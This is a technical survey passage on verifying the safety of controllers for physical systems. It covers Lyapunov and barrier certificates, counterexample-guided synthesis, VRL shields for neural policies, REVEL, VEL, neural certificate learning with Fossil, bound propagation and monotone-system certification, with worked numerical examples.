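A Lyapunov function proves that a system is stable, meaning that it settles at an equilibrium. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) compares the function to stored energy. The function has its minimum only at the equilibrium and decreases along every nearby trajectory. For x′ = 0.7x, the function V(x) = x² falls to 49% of its previous value at each step. With the disturbance restored, V can increase when x is near zero, and the state keeps moving around there.

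Stability doesn't guarantee safety. The cart comes to rest within two steps from any start, but if it starts at p = 0.9 and v = 0.5, it overshoots the end of the track before stopping. A Lyapunov function V can still help prove safety, because a trajectory can't leave the region where V is below a given value. If that region contains every starting state and no unsafe one, V minus that value is a barrier certificate.

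A control barrier function applies to the plant alone, whereas the certificates so far apply to a finished controller. It proves that every state in a region has at least one available command that keeps the system in that region. For the plant x′ = 1.2x + u + d, one such function is x² − 1. At x = 1, for example, any command from −0.8 to −0.3 keeps the next state between −1 and 1. A control Lyapunov function proves that some command always moves the system towards its equilibrium. Abate notes that the controller can then choose each command by solving an optimisation problem.

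### What a counterexample proves

With an incomplete verifier, a counterexample may or may not show that the controller is at fault. This affects what the synthesiser can conclude from it:

- **A simulated run that enters an unsafe state** rules out the controller for that model, since no certificate can exist.
- **A starting state outside the maximal output admissible set** also rules out the controller for the linear model. A cart that starts at p = 0.6 with v = 0.6, for example, has its next position at 1.2.
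- **A state that breaks a barrier condition** rules out only the combination of this controller and this E. Suppose x starts between −0.2 and 0.2, and the candidate is x² − 0.04. From x = 0.2, a disturbance of 0.1 leads to 0.24, where E is positive. The controller u = −0.5x is safe, but the proposed invariant is too small, and x² − 1 would have worked.
- **A starting state that no proof yet covers** tells the synthesiser where to work next, but the current controller may well be safe there. VRL uses counterexamples of this kind, and looks for a controller it can prove safe near the uncovered state.

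If the verifier is complete, running out of candidates proves that the template contains no correct program. Inconclusive counterexamples remove this guarantee, because the synthesiser may discard correct controllers that the verifier could not prove safe. Any controller the verifier accepts is still proven safe.

### What the proof assumes

Each proof relies on equations that describe the plant. Aegis estimates them by changing the state and the command slightly and recording the effect, and its proof applies to the resulting linear model. For a pendulum, gravity's pull is proportional to the sine of the angle from upright, and the linear model replaces the sine with the angle. This overstates the pull by about 5% at 30° and by 57% at 90°. Zhu and colleagues use polynomial approximations, which can remain accurate at larger angles.

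The disturbance must also stay within its assumed bound. The controller u = −0.5x would tolerate disturbances of up to 0.3, but one of 0.4 could push the state from 1 to 1.1. Zhu and colleagues assume that engineers can estimate tight bounds by fitting a normal distribution to observations. A normal distribution has no largest value, so any finite bound leaves some chance of a greater disturbance.

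A step-by-step proof covers only the moments when the controller reads the state, not the motion in between. Euler's method also introduces an error. If a state grows exponentially at a rate of 2 per second, Euler's method with steps of 0.1 seconds gives growth of 20% per step, but the true figure is 22.1%. Certificates for continuous motion avoid both problems, but they assume that the controller reacts continuously, which a digital controller doesn't.

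Finally, the mathematics assumes exact arithmetic. Computers usually round numbers, both when they run the controller and when they search for its certificate.

### Certificates that are slightly wrong

Roux (2022), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, shows how rounding can produce a false proof. The example is a loop that replaces x₁ with x₁x₂ and then sets x₂ to −x₁, starting from any point within 1.5 of the origin. A numerical solver proposed the invariant p ≥ 0, where:

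p = 1 + 2.46x₁² + 2.46x₂² − 2.46x₁²x₂² − 0.0000005x₁⁴ − 0.0000005x₂⁴

The last two coefficients are tiny, but the answer is badly wrong. From the allowed starting point x₁ = x₂ = 1.06, p falls to about −2.4 after three passes through the loop, and the values then grow without limit. Roux says such methods "can yield incorrect results without warning".

The remedy is to separate finding a certificate from checking it. Wherever the numbers 0.98 and 2 in the identity for u = −0.5x came from, anyone can check them by multiplying out the brackets. *ValidSDP* (Martin-Dorel and Roux, 2023) explains that exact methods can decide any polynomial inequality but require a lot of computation. The established alternative, which the paper describes as simple but computationally demanding, is to find the answer with a numerical solver and check it with exact fractions. ValidSDP instead checks the answer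 with floating-point computations, the rounded arithmetic of ordinary computers. This check is part of a formal proof in Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. *Formal Proofs for Nonlinear Optimization* (2014) also uses Coq, but it bounds the rounding error and verifies the corrected result with exact fractions.

*Pegasus* rounds the solver's coefficients and then tests the certificate with an exact algorithm. In one example, trajectories leave a candidate invariant further out, although in a narrower view it appears to separate the starting states from the unsafe ones. *Synthesizing Invariant Clusters for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2019) also checks its results symbolically. It mentions two alternatives, which are calculating the precision the solver needs for a reliable answer and solving the whole problem exactly, though the latter is practical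 only for small problems.

Rechecking catches false certificates, but it can also reject one that is almost right. In the identity for u = −0.5x, the square (0.7x − d)² expands to 0.49x² − 1.4xd + d². If a solver returned 0.4899 instead of 0.49, the expression would be −0.0001 at x = 1 and d = 0.7, and the proof would fail. Multipliers of 0.7 and 4 would avoid this because they leave 0.26 + 0.21x² − 1.4xd + 3d², which stays positive if its coefficients change slightly. Not every problem has a solution that tolerates small errors. Monniaux (2009), in *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach*, found that translating polynomial inequalities into semidefinite programs generally produces degenerate problems, which numerical methods have trouble solving. A verifier can then fail to prove that a safe controller is safe, even though a valid certificate exists within its template.

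## Turning a neural policy into a verified program and shield

VRL synthesises a simple program that imitates the neural network, and proves that program safe rather than verifying the network itself. It then uses the program and its proof as a shield. Zhu and colleagues published the method in 2019, and Shi and colleagues later chose it as the baseline for Aegis. Engineers give VRL a model of the plant, a safety property, a trained network that it can query, and templates for the program and its barrier certificate.

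### A safe program that resembles the network

VRL looks for the program

P* = arg max d(π, P), over all P in Safe

where π is the network, d measures how closely P resembles it, and Safe is the set of programs in the template that the verifier can prove safe.

The proof makes the program a reliable fallback, and its resemblance to the network should keep interventions rare. A program that steers the plant much as the network does is likely to have an invariant containing the states the plant reaches under the network. Zhu and colleagues expect this but don't prove it. VRL's shield never compares the two commands directly, so it would still interrupt the network often if the program imitated the network closely but had a small invariant.

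To measure how closely the program resembles the network, VRL simulates the program and compares its command with the network's at every state it reaches. A safe state scores the negative of the distance between the two commands, and an unsafe state scores a large fixed penalty. Simulating the program includes states that it reaches through its own imitation errors and that the network would not reach.

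For the pendulum, Zhu and colleagues use the template θ₁η + θ₂ω. VRL fills in the constants by random search:

```
θ = (0, 0)
repeat until θ settles:
    δ = a random direction
    A = score of simulated runs with constants θ + νδ
    B = score of simulated runs with constants θ − νδ
    θ = θ + α × (A − B)/ν × δ
```

Here ν is the size of the trial step and α scales each update. Suppose there is one constant, currently −10, with δ = 1, ν = 0.1 and α = 0.01. If the score is −52 at −9.9 and −50 at −10.1, the update moves the constant to −10.2. The method needs no derivatives of the network or the plant. For the pendulum with the 90° limit, it produced −12.05η − 5.87ω.

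The penalty steers the search away from unsafe programs but doesn't prove that the result is safe. VRL therefore passes the finished program to a sum-of-squares solver, which looks for a polynomial barrier certificate that never rises. In the main experiments, the polynomials had degree 4 or less.

A single example suggests that training a neural network first can be useful even when the final controller has only two constants. Zhu and colleagues tried to train a linear program directly for a pendulum whose command had to stay strictly between −1 and 1. Neither reinforcement learning nor random search produced a suitable program, despite many attempts at tuning. Imitating a trained network quickly produced one.

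### Splitting up the starting states

Sometimes VRL can't find one linear program that it can prove safe from every starting state. Its CEGIS loop then builds several programs, each with its own invariant:

```
proved = empty list
while some starting state is outside every invariant in proved:
    s = one such state
    r = diameter of the set of starting states
    repeat:
        region = starting states within r of s
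        P = program that imitates the network from region
        I = invariant that proves P safe from region
        if the solver finds I:
            add (P, I) to proved and leave the inner loop
        otherwise: r = r/2
return proved
```

The radius r begins at the full diameter, so VRL first tries to cover all the starting states at once. After each failure it halves r and synthesises a new program for the smaller region. Once a proof succeeds, an SMT solver searches for a starting state outside all the invariants, to use as the next counterexample.

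VRL stores finished programs, whereas the standard CEGIS loop stores failing inputs, all of which every new candidate must handle. A new program in VRL needs to work only near the latest counterexample, because the earlier programs already handle the states they cover.

The combined controller tests the invariants in order and runs the program belonging to the first one that contains the current state. That program keeps the next state in the same invariant, so the union of the invariants is also an invariant. When the loop ends, the union includes every starting state, and it contains no unsafe state because none of the invariants does. Because the state stays in the current program's invariant, the controller can only switch to a program earlier in the order. A controller made of n programs therefore switches at most n − 1 times.

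### The Duffing oscillator

Zhu and colleagues demonstrate the loop on the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. With position x, velocity y and command a, its equations of motion are:

dx/dt = y
dy/dt = −0.6y − x − x³ + a

The position may start from −2.5 to 2.5 and the velocity from −2 to 2. A state is unsafe if either exceeds 5 in magnitude. The program template is θ₁x + θ₂y.

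VRL first picked the starting state (−0.46, −0.36). In a region around it, the loop found the program 0.39x − 1.41y and a certificate E₁. The solver then found that E₁ did not cover the starting state (2.249, 2), where its value is about 1,129. VRL used this counterexample to synthesise a second program, 0.88x − 2.34y, with the certificate:

E₂ = 12.8x⁴ + 0.9x³y − 0.2x²y² − 5.9x³ − 1.5xy² − 0.3y³ + 2.2x² + 4.7xy + 40.4y² − 619

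At (2.249, 2), E₂ is about −164, so the second invariant contains the state. Each of the starting box's four corners lies in exactly one invariant. E₁ is negative only at the two corners where x = −2.5, and E₂ is negative only at the two where x = 2.5. The SMT solver confirmed that the two invariants together contain the whole box, and the loop stopped.

Zhu and colleagues say that neither program enforces safety by itself from all the starting states. What the loop established is weaker, namely that neither invariant covers them all. In fact, the second program would be safe from the whole box if it could react continuously. Under its command, dy/dt = −2.94y − 0.12x − x³. Consider the function:

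V = y²/2 + 0.06x² + x⁴/4

V changes at the rate −2.94y², so it never rises. It is at most 12.14 in the starting box and at least 12.5 at every unsafe state, so no trajectory starting in the box can reach an unsafe state. A similar calculation shows that the first program is safe when started from (2.249, 2), the counterexample that led VRL to replace it there.

The polynomial V − 12.3 fits the degree-4 template, but VRL's solver could not have returned it, because VRL does not allow the polynomial to increase, even slightly. When y = 0 and x ≠ 0, one Euler step leaves x unchanged and makes y slightly non-zero, which raises V.

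### The shield's rule

A proof about the program doesn't apply to the network, so the shield predicts the state each of the network's commands would lead to. If one of the invariants contains that state, the shield lets the command through. Otherwise, it sends the program's command. Either way, the next state is inside the combined invariant, so the same argument holds at the following step.

Suppose the Duffing oscillator is at x = 0 and y = 3.9, with a control step of 0.01 seconds. Only the second invariant contains this state. A command of −5 would lead to a velocity of about 3.83, where E₂ is negative, so the shield would allow the command. A command of 20 would raise the velocity to about 4.08, which is outside both invariants, so the shield would replace the command with −2.34 × 3.9, or about −9.1. A velocity of 4.08 is still below the limit of 5, but VRL has no proof that either program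 could keep the system safe from there.

The combined program ends with an instruction to abort if no invariant contains the current state. In the model, a shielded system never reaches this line. A real plant could reach it after an unexpectedly strong gust, and the shield would then have no command proven safe to send.

### What the experiments found

Zhu and colleagues tested VRL on 15 simulated plants with 2 to 18 state variables. They ran each plant 1,000 times, for 5,000 steps of 0.01 seconds. A standard desktop computer did all the work. These seven plants show the range of results:

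| Plant | Variables | Failures without shield | Programs joined | Network training (s) | Shield synthesis (s) | Added running time | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 3 | 0 | 1 | 944 | 68 | 2.03% | 0 |
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 2 | 990 | 67 | 6.41% | 185 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 3 | 962 | 1,107 | 9.65% | 65 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 4 | 990 | 998 | 5.62% | 1,799 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 1 | 990 | 185 | 4.66% | 236 |
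| 8-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1 | 1,165 | 1,217 | 6.05% | 1,080 |
| Oscillator | 18 | 371 | 1 | 1,023 | 618 | 21.31% | 93,703 |

The shields prevented every failure. Without shields, the networks for eight of the 15 plants failed 805 times in total. The networks for the other seven never failed and their shields never intervened, so those seven tests provide little evidence of how well a shield handles a bad network.

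The pendulum's limit was 23° in this test, only 3° beyond the largest starting angle. VRL needed three linear programs to cover the starting states, and synthesis took longer than training the network. This also happened with the cart-pole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, and with the platoon, a line of eight cars that must keep a safe distance apart. Eleven of the 15 plants needed only one program, so only four plants in the main results tested the splitting procedure.

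Even the oscillator's shield, which intervened most often, overrode fewer than 2% of commands. But the number of interventions per failure ranged from about one for the quadcopter to 27 for the platoon and more than 250 for the oscillator.

Zhu and colleagues explain that one correction often leaves the system in a state where the network immediately outputs another unsafe command. In the platoon, the shield intervened several times in a row before the cars reached a state where the network's commands were safe, and every intervention occurred when the situation was actually unsafe. The oscillator combines two switching variables with a 16-variable filter that smooths the signal. Its network often moved back and forth across the safety limit, so the shield intervened frequently throughout many runs.

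About 74% of the shield's interventions on the oscillator prevented an unsafe decision. The remaining 24,000 or so were unnecessary, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the penalty for unsafe states. That penalty dominates the score when the network makes many unsafe decisions, so the search favours a cautious program over one that resembles the network.

The experiments also support keeping the network. On all 15 plants, the program alone took longer than the shielded network to bring the system to a steady state. The difference was small for the DC motor (12.2 steps against 11.9) but much larger for the cart-pole (about 1,913 against 681) and the self-driving car (514 against 146).

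### New shields for changed environments

A shield proved for one plant may be useless after the plant changes. Zhu and colleagues trained larger networks, each of which took at least 1,500 seconds, and then altered the simulated environment. They kept the networks as they were and synthesised new shields:

| Change | Failures without shield | Synthesis (s) | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 239 | 8 |
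| Pendulum: 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 581 | 8,748 |
| Pendulum: 0.15 m longer | 76 | 483 | 7,060 |
| Self-driving car: new obstacle | 203 | 392 | 108,320 |

The new shields prevented all these failures and took much less time to build than retraining the networks would have taken. For the cart-pole, the old network was still nearly good enough. The car's network had never had to avoid an obstacle, and its shield overrode about 2% of all commands, or more than 500 for each failure it prevented, so the shield was doing part of the steering. Zhu and colleagues don't report how quickly the shielded systems settled in the changed environments, so the tests show that a shield can keep an old network safe, but not how much of the network's performance remains.

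Someone also has to know about the change, because a new proof requires a model updated with the longer pole or the extra obstacle. If the pendulum gained 0.3 kg without anyone noticing, its old shield would still use predictions for the lighter pendulum.

### Limits of the method

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the CEGIS loop may never finish, though it did on all 15 plants. If VRL can't prove any program safe near a counterexample, it halves the region indefinitely. The network itself may be unsafe from that state, or the template may be too simple. The loop doesn't distinguish between these cases, so an engineer has to decide when to stop it and what to change.

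Choosing the templates can also require knowledge of the plant. VRL reduces this work by adding the conditional branches itself, but the user must still choose the form of each branch and the maximum degree of the certificate. If that degree is too low, the method can fail. With polynomials of degree 2 instead of 4, VRL found no adequate invariant for the pendulum within two hours.

VRL uses Euler's method in both the proof and the shield's predictions, so an approximation error could invalidate the proof and also prevent the shield from detecting the problem. Zhu and colleagues mention the more accurate Runge-Kutta methods as an alternative, but these would make proofs harder. For the Duffing oscillator, the usual fourth-order version would raise the degree of the next-state polynomial from 3 to 9.

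### REVEL: a shield that changes during training

VRL builds its shield after the network has been trained, so the shield offers no protection during training. A shield built beforehand can protect the network as it learns, but may keep it from finding better ways to control the plant. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with REVEL, which updates the shield as the network improves.

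REVEL starts with a safe controller g that a person has written, together with an invariant that proves it safe. It then repeats three steps:

- It trains a network f to imitate g.
- It improves f by reinforcement learning, with g and its invariant as the shield.
- It synthesises a new safe controller that resembles the improved network, and a new invariant to go with it.

The shield lets the network act only if every possible next state under a worst-case model is inside the invariant. VRL's pseudocode checks a single predicted state, which is enough only if there is no disturbance.

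REVEL's controllers are also linear programs joined by conditions, but REVEL divides a region so that the pieces can imitate the network more closely, whereas VRL splits the starting states when a proof fails. For each piece, REVEL finds a range of coefficients that it can prove safe, adjusts the coefficients to match the network, and moves them back into the range if they leave it. It then calculates a new range around the result, so it only needs to prove safety for programs near the current one.

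REVEL outperformed a version with a fixed shield on four of ten test problems, by a large margin on two of them. In one problem, a robot had to go around a forbidden area. The fixed shield bent the robot's path sharply where it intervened, while REVEL learned a smooth path. Two standard learning algorithms without proven shields each broke the safety rules on eight of the ten problems.

Shield synthesis took 87% of REVEL's computing time on average, excluding two problems with simple safety properties. On the slowest problem, updating the network took 4,332 seconds and updating the shield took 27,818, or nearly eight hours. Verifying the networks instead looked worse, since leading tools could not verify any of them within half an hour. REVEL also relies on its worst-case model being correct from the start, and Anderson and colleagues built these models by hand.

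### VEL: learning from a failed proof

When a proof fails, VRL uses only the fact that it failed. VEL, the system in *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis* (Wang and Zhu, 2023), also uses the extent of the failure. VEL trains a program to control the plant on its own, starting with a method from *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles* (Qiu and Zhu, 2022) that learns such programs without a neural network to imitate.

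VEL's verifier calculates a set that contains every state the plant could be in during each control interval, including between readings. If one of these sets extends 0.03 into a forbidden area, the loss is 0.03, and a loss of zero proves the program correct. To reduce the loss, VEL changes the program's constants slightly in opposite directions and compares the results of the two attempted proofs. VRL's random search does the same with simulated runs.

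This helps with programs that are safe but hard to verify. The calculated sets are always at least as large as the true ones, and the excess tends to grow over time. In one example, a program passed extensive simulated tests, but the verifier could not prove that it always reached its target. More simulated runs would not have helped, because the program already did well in them. VEL can instead search for a program whose calculated sets stay small.

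VEL produced verified programs for all 14 of its test problems, seven at the first attempt and the rest after using the learning loop. For an adaptive cruise controller, the whole process took 196 seconds, including about 6 to verify the final program. By comparison, one neural-network verifier ran for over 13,000 seconds on a single problem and produced bounds too loose to use.

Wang and Zhu say that VEL needs no shield because the controller itself is verified. This depends on a program performing as well as a network, and they cite results from Qiu and Zhu in which it did. VRL's programs, however, were slower than its shielded networks on every plant. Both results can hold because VRL's programs are trained to imitate a network under a heavy safety penalty, while Qiu and Zhu's are trained directly for reward. VEL's task is also easier in some respects. Most of its proofs cover a fixed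 period, only three cover unlimited time, and many of its starting sets are tiny. In the example above, each of the two state variables starts within a range 0.02 wide. VEL can also get stuck at a loss above zero, and then it gives no proof.

### Later work, to 2026

Zhu has continued to work on programs as controllers. In *Reward-Guided Synthesis of Intelligent Agents with Control Structures*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2024) present ReGuS, which uses reward to guide the search for a program. They report that it outperforms leading reinforcement-learning algorithms on driving, locomotion and object-manipulation tasks.

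Other researchers have returned to verifying the network itself, which Zhu and colleagues found ineffective in 2019. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) describes a CEGIS loop that trains a neural controller and a neural certificate together. When the verifier finds a counterexample, the loop adds several nearby points to the training data so that the networks learn to behave well around it. If the verifier finds no more counterexamples, the proof is complete and the controller needs no separate fallback program.

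*Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems* (2025) divides the starting states into groups, as VRL does, but trains a separate agent for each group. Its verifier samples the combined controller's behaviour, so its guarantee holds with a chosen probability and confidence, whereas VRL's guarantee covers every case in the model.

The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) identifies two weaknesses of CEGIS for neural controllers. Training usually needs a specially designed starting point, and the trained network may still be hard to verify. As an alternative, the tutorial describes certified training, which uses the verifier's bounds as the training objective, much as VEL does for programs. This method trains on whole regions of states and splits them into smaller ones as training proceeds.

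## Neural networks and language models as the source of candidates

If a verifier never accepts an unsafe controller, its proof holds no matter how the controller and its certificate were produced. VRL gets its programs from random search and its certificates from a sum-of-squares solver, which can only return polynomials. Other systems train a neural network to act as the certificate, the controller or both. More recently, researchers have asked language models to write certificates and controllers as formulas.

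### Training on sampled states

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, train a controller and a Lyapunov function together. The Lyapunov function V is a network that takes a state and returns one number. The learner draws N sample states and minimises a loss that grows if V is negative or rising at any of them, or isn't zero at the equilibrium:

L = (1/N) Σ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, V̇(xᵢ))] + V(0)²

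Here V̇ is the rate at which V changes as the plant moves under the current controller. Each max term is zero where its condition holds and grows with the size of the violation. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights of V and the controller's constants in small steps to reduce the loss.

The verifier, which Chang and colleagues call a falsifier, searches the whole region for a state that breaks a condition. It adds any such state to the samples, and training resumes. A counterexample doesn't come with a correct answer, as an ordinary training example does, so the learner calculates the penalty at that state from the conditions.

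We can follow a round by hand on a system that Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *Fossil 2.0*, use to introduce their software:

dx/dt = y − x³
dy/dt = −x

Suppose the candidate is V = x² + cy² with c = 0.5. Its rate of change is 2(1 − c)xy − 2x⁴. At the sample (0.8, 0.5) this is −0.42, so the condition holds. At (0.5, 0.8) it is +0.275, so the verifier can return that state as a counterexample. The state then adds a penalty of 0.275 to the sum in the loss. The learner can reduce this penalty by increasing c, and the penalty reaches zero when c is about 0.84.

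Adding one counterexample to a thousand training samples has little effect on the average loss. In their work on k-inductive certificates, Wooding and colleagues therefore add 10 or 20 points around each counterexample to give that region more weight in the next round of training.

### Why zero loss is not a proof

At c = 1, the rate of change of V in the example is −2x⁴, which is never positive, so the loss is zero on any set of samples. But V must fall at every state other than the equilibrium, and at (0, 0.5) it stays constant. The verifier rejects the candidate and returns that state. The penalty there is zero, so gradient descent has no loss to reduce. A network that outputs zero everywhere also has zero loss.

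Adding a margin to the loss fixes this. The loss that Wooding and colleagues use for barrier certificates penalises a starting state unless the certificate is below zero by at least a chosen amount, and it handles the other conditions the same way. With a margin on V̇, the loss would penalise the state (0, 0.5), and the learner could reduce the penalty by adding a term in xy. For example, the function x² − 0.01xy + y² decreases at every state whose distance from the origin is between 0.1 and 1.

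Closer to the origin, it still rises at some states, such as (0.05, 0), and every other quadratic function also fails somewhere in that region. Chang and colleagues exclude a tiny ball around the equilibrium from the check, because disturbances that small are physically insignificant and numerical methods are unreliable there. The proof then shows that the system gets close to its equilibrium, but does not show what it does inside the ball.

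### What a sound verifier makes up for

Chang and colleagues use dReal, an SMT solver that accepts functions such as sine and tanh. If dReal reports that no state violates the conditions, that result is always correct. Otherwise it returns a state that satisfies the formula for a violation, loosened slightly according to a chosen tolerance δ, so the candidate may still meet the conditions there by a narrow margin.

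Such a spurious counterexample can't lead to a false proof. It adds a sample whose penalty is zero or nearly zero, and the next candidate has to pass the same check. But it can waste time, and if every candidate satisfies the conditions only narrowly, the loop may never stop.

For the same reason, poor samples or unlucky training can prevent the loop from finding a certificate but can't make it accept a bad one. The starting point also affects whether training succeeds. Chang and colleagues found it hard to learn good controllers from random initial constants, so they initialise the controller with a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard linear controller designed for the plant's behaviour near equilibrium. The Lyapunov network can start with random weights.

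They report that the learned controllers had much larger verified regions of attraction than existing methods could establish. A region of attraction is a set of states from which the system settles at its equilibrium without leaving the set. Their controllers were almost always linear, and the neural network served as the certificate.

### From Lyapunov functions to Fossil

*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) used neural networks for the plant model, the controller and the Lyapunov function. *PolarNet* (2026) describes learning the controller and the Lyapunov function together as the common approach in the field, though some methods don't use a falsifier.

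*PolarNet* also describes using projected gradient descent to find counterexamples more quickly. The search starts at some state and moves in the direction that increases the violation, returning to the permitted region whenever it leaves. This makes training more efficient, but the search can miss a violation.

Fossil is a general tool built on this loop. Its first version produced Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates for continuous-time plants. Fossil 2.0 also handles discrete-time plants and can train a neural controller alongside the certificate, using a separate loss term that rewards the controller for moving the state towards the origin. The tool then checks the trained certificate with an SMT solver (Z3, dReal or CVC5).

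Fossil 2.0 also covers requirements that combine safety with reaching a goal. Edwards and colleagues point out that proving a system reaches its goal while avoiding the unsafe states does not rule out that it later leaves the goal and becomes unsafe. Fossil therefore has separate certificates for reaching a set and remaining there.

### Random disturbances

These certificates assume that any disturbance has a known limit. Suppose instead that the plant under u = −0.5x, given by x′ = 0.7x + d, has a normally distributed disturbance d with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05. Because d has no limit, the state is certain to leave the safe range eventually. A proof can then establish only a probability, such as the chance that x gets within 0.1 of zero before |x| reaches 1.

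The certificate for this is a supermartingale, a function whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. Here we can use V = x². Its expected next value is 0.49x² + 0.0025, which is below x² whenever |x| is more than about 0.07, so V falls on average until the state reaches its target. By a standard inequality, a non-negative supermartingale reaches a given level with probability at most its starting value divided by that level. If x starts between −0.2 and 0.2, V starts at no more than 0.04, and the unsafe level is 1. The system therefore reaches the target first with probability at least 96%.

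The true figure is much higher. A jump from 0.2 to 1 in one step would take a disturbance of about 17 standard deviations. A different function, such as a neural network, could give a tighter bound.

Chatterjee, Žikelić and colleagues work on the learner-verifier method for plants with random disturbances. The loop is the same, but verification is harder because the verifier must bound an average over all disturbances at every state. Abate lists supermartingale certificates for several requirements, including safety, reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states, and repeatedly returning to a set of states.

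### Checking larger networks

An SMT solver checks the network using its exact formula, which contains a non-linear function for every neuron. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) identify this check as the main bottleneck, which limits both the size of the network and the number of state variables. They replace the exact formula with bounds that are easier to calculate.

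The simplest bounds are intervals. Suppose part of a network computes x − 0.9x, with x between 0 and 1. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.9, so interval arithmetic puts the difference between −0.9 and 1. The true range is only 0 to 0.1, because both terms contain the same x, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each term depends on the input by bounding every intermediate result above and below with linear functions of that input. In this example the terms combine to 0.1x, so the bound is exact. Some error enters at each non-linear neuron, where the method encloses the curve between two straight lines.

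A control barrier function also has to satisfy a condition on its rate of change, which depends on the network's gradient multiplied by the equations of motion. Vertovec and colleagues extend linear bounds to the gradient and to these products. They then divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. A linear function takes its smallest value over a simplex at a corner, so checking the corners is enough. There are three possible results:

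- The bounds prove the condition throughout the simplex.
- The bounds prove that some state in the simplex breaks the condition, which gives a genuine counterexample.
- The bounds are too loose to settle the matter, so the verifier cuts the simplex in two along its longest edge and checks both halves.

Vertovec and colleagues compared this method with dReal on identical trained networks. They ran everything on an ordinary desktop computer with a modest graphics card:

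| Neurons in each hidden layer | Bound propagation (s) | Regions examined | dReal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.66 | 1,432 | 635 |
| 64, 64 | 5.83 | 3,554 | 1,820 |
| 64, 64 | 25.37 | 25,446 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 144.68 | 9,142 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.86 | 4,608 | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 2,146.84 | 3,026,098 | not applicable |

On the two problems that both methods solved, bound propagation was more than 300 times faster. Its running time depends on the size of the network, which affects how long each region takes to examine, and on the problem, which determines how many regions there are. With two layers of 64 neurons, it examined roughly 600 to 1,400 regions a second, compared with about 63 for the largest network. Four of the networks had the same size, yet one took nearly 36 minutes to verify and another less than two seconds.

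Most of the splitting happens where the barrier function or its condition is close to zero. A candidate that satisfies its conditions with a margin should therefore be quicker to verify, which is another reason to train for one.

### Plants with unknown equations

Both kinds of verifier need a model of the plant. Wooding and colleagues derive one from a short recording. The user lists every term that could appear in the equations, such as x₁, sin²x₁ or e^(−x₁), and the recording determines the coefficients. If the next state is ax + bx², two observed steps are normally enough to find a and b, because each step gives one equation.

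Their hardest example has two state variables and a list of six possible terms, so they recorded seven states. The certificate was a network with four hidden neurons, two using sine and two using cosine. They trained it on 1,000 samples, and dReal rejected the first candidate. After they added 20 points around the counterexample and retrained, dReal found no violation. A polynomial system with only two hidden neurons needed seven iterations, and a pendulum needed 32 neurons. These networks are much smaller than those of Vertovec and colleagues. Wooding and colleagues acknowledge that their method scales no better than other loops that use SMT solvers.

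Wooding and colleagues use a relaxed condition that lets the certificate rise for a few steps. They checked each finished certificate against the usual condition, under which it may never rise, and each one failed. For the hardest example, they conclude that only the relaxed condition could have given a valid solution. The check doesn't establish that, because they had trained the certificate to satisfy the weaker condition, and a different function might satisfy the stronger one. They also observed that relaxed certificates took fewer rounds to find across various simulations, which is better evidence for the relaxation.

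The plant is also "unknown" only in a limited sense. The list must include every term in the true equations, and the recording must be free of noise, although Wooding and colleagues say the method could be extended to noisy data. If friction adds a term that is not on the list, the proof does not apply to the real plant.

### Plants in which more always leads to more

For some plants, a finite number of simulations can replace the verifier. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) studies monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. Traffic is one example, since more cars on a road now don't lead to fewer cars later.

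The plant x′ = 0.7x + d is monotone. If the only danger were x exceeding 1, a single calculation at x = 1 and d = 0.1 would cover every safe state and every disturbance, because no other case leads to a next state above 0.8. In general, the method divides the states into boxes and runs the simulator only from their lowest and highest corners. The certificate is a network whose design ensures that its output also never falls when a state variable rises.

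The loss therefore covers a finite list of corners, which represent all the states in between. If training brings this loss to zero, the certificate is valid everywhere, without an SMT solver or bound propagation. Otherwise, the method can divide the boxes further or use conditions that span K steps instead of one.

Alavi and colleagues used Fossil 2.0 as one of their baselines on models of interacting populations. With two state variables, Fossil took 47.5 seconds and their method 5.2. With three or more, Fossil did not converge within 12 hours, but their method handled 100 variables in about 10 seconds. It also certified some much larger systems:

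| System | State variables | K | Simulator queries | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting populations | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 62 |
| Road traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 542 |
| Power-network oscillators | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 787 |
| Ribosome flow | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | about 14,100 |

In each row, the number of queries equals the number of state variables plus three times K plus one, so it grows in proportion to the size of the system. Fossil is a general tool that does not use monotonicity, so the comparison shows how much using monotonicity helps, not that Fossil is a poor tool.

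The structure excludes many plants that need shields. The cart under u = −p − 2v isn't monotone, because a higher position leads to a lower next velocity. The theory also requires the unsafe states to lie above a threshold, which suits traffic density or drug dose but not a pendulum, which can fall to either side. Any controller the method synthesises must also be monotone, which rules out u = −0.5x because its command falls as x rises.

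Alavi and colleagues reply that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, and that methods for monotone systems often carry over. Their experiments use systems that are already monotone, so they don't test how well the embedding works for a plant like the cart.

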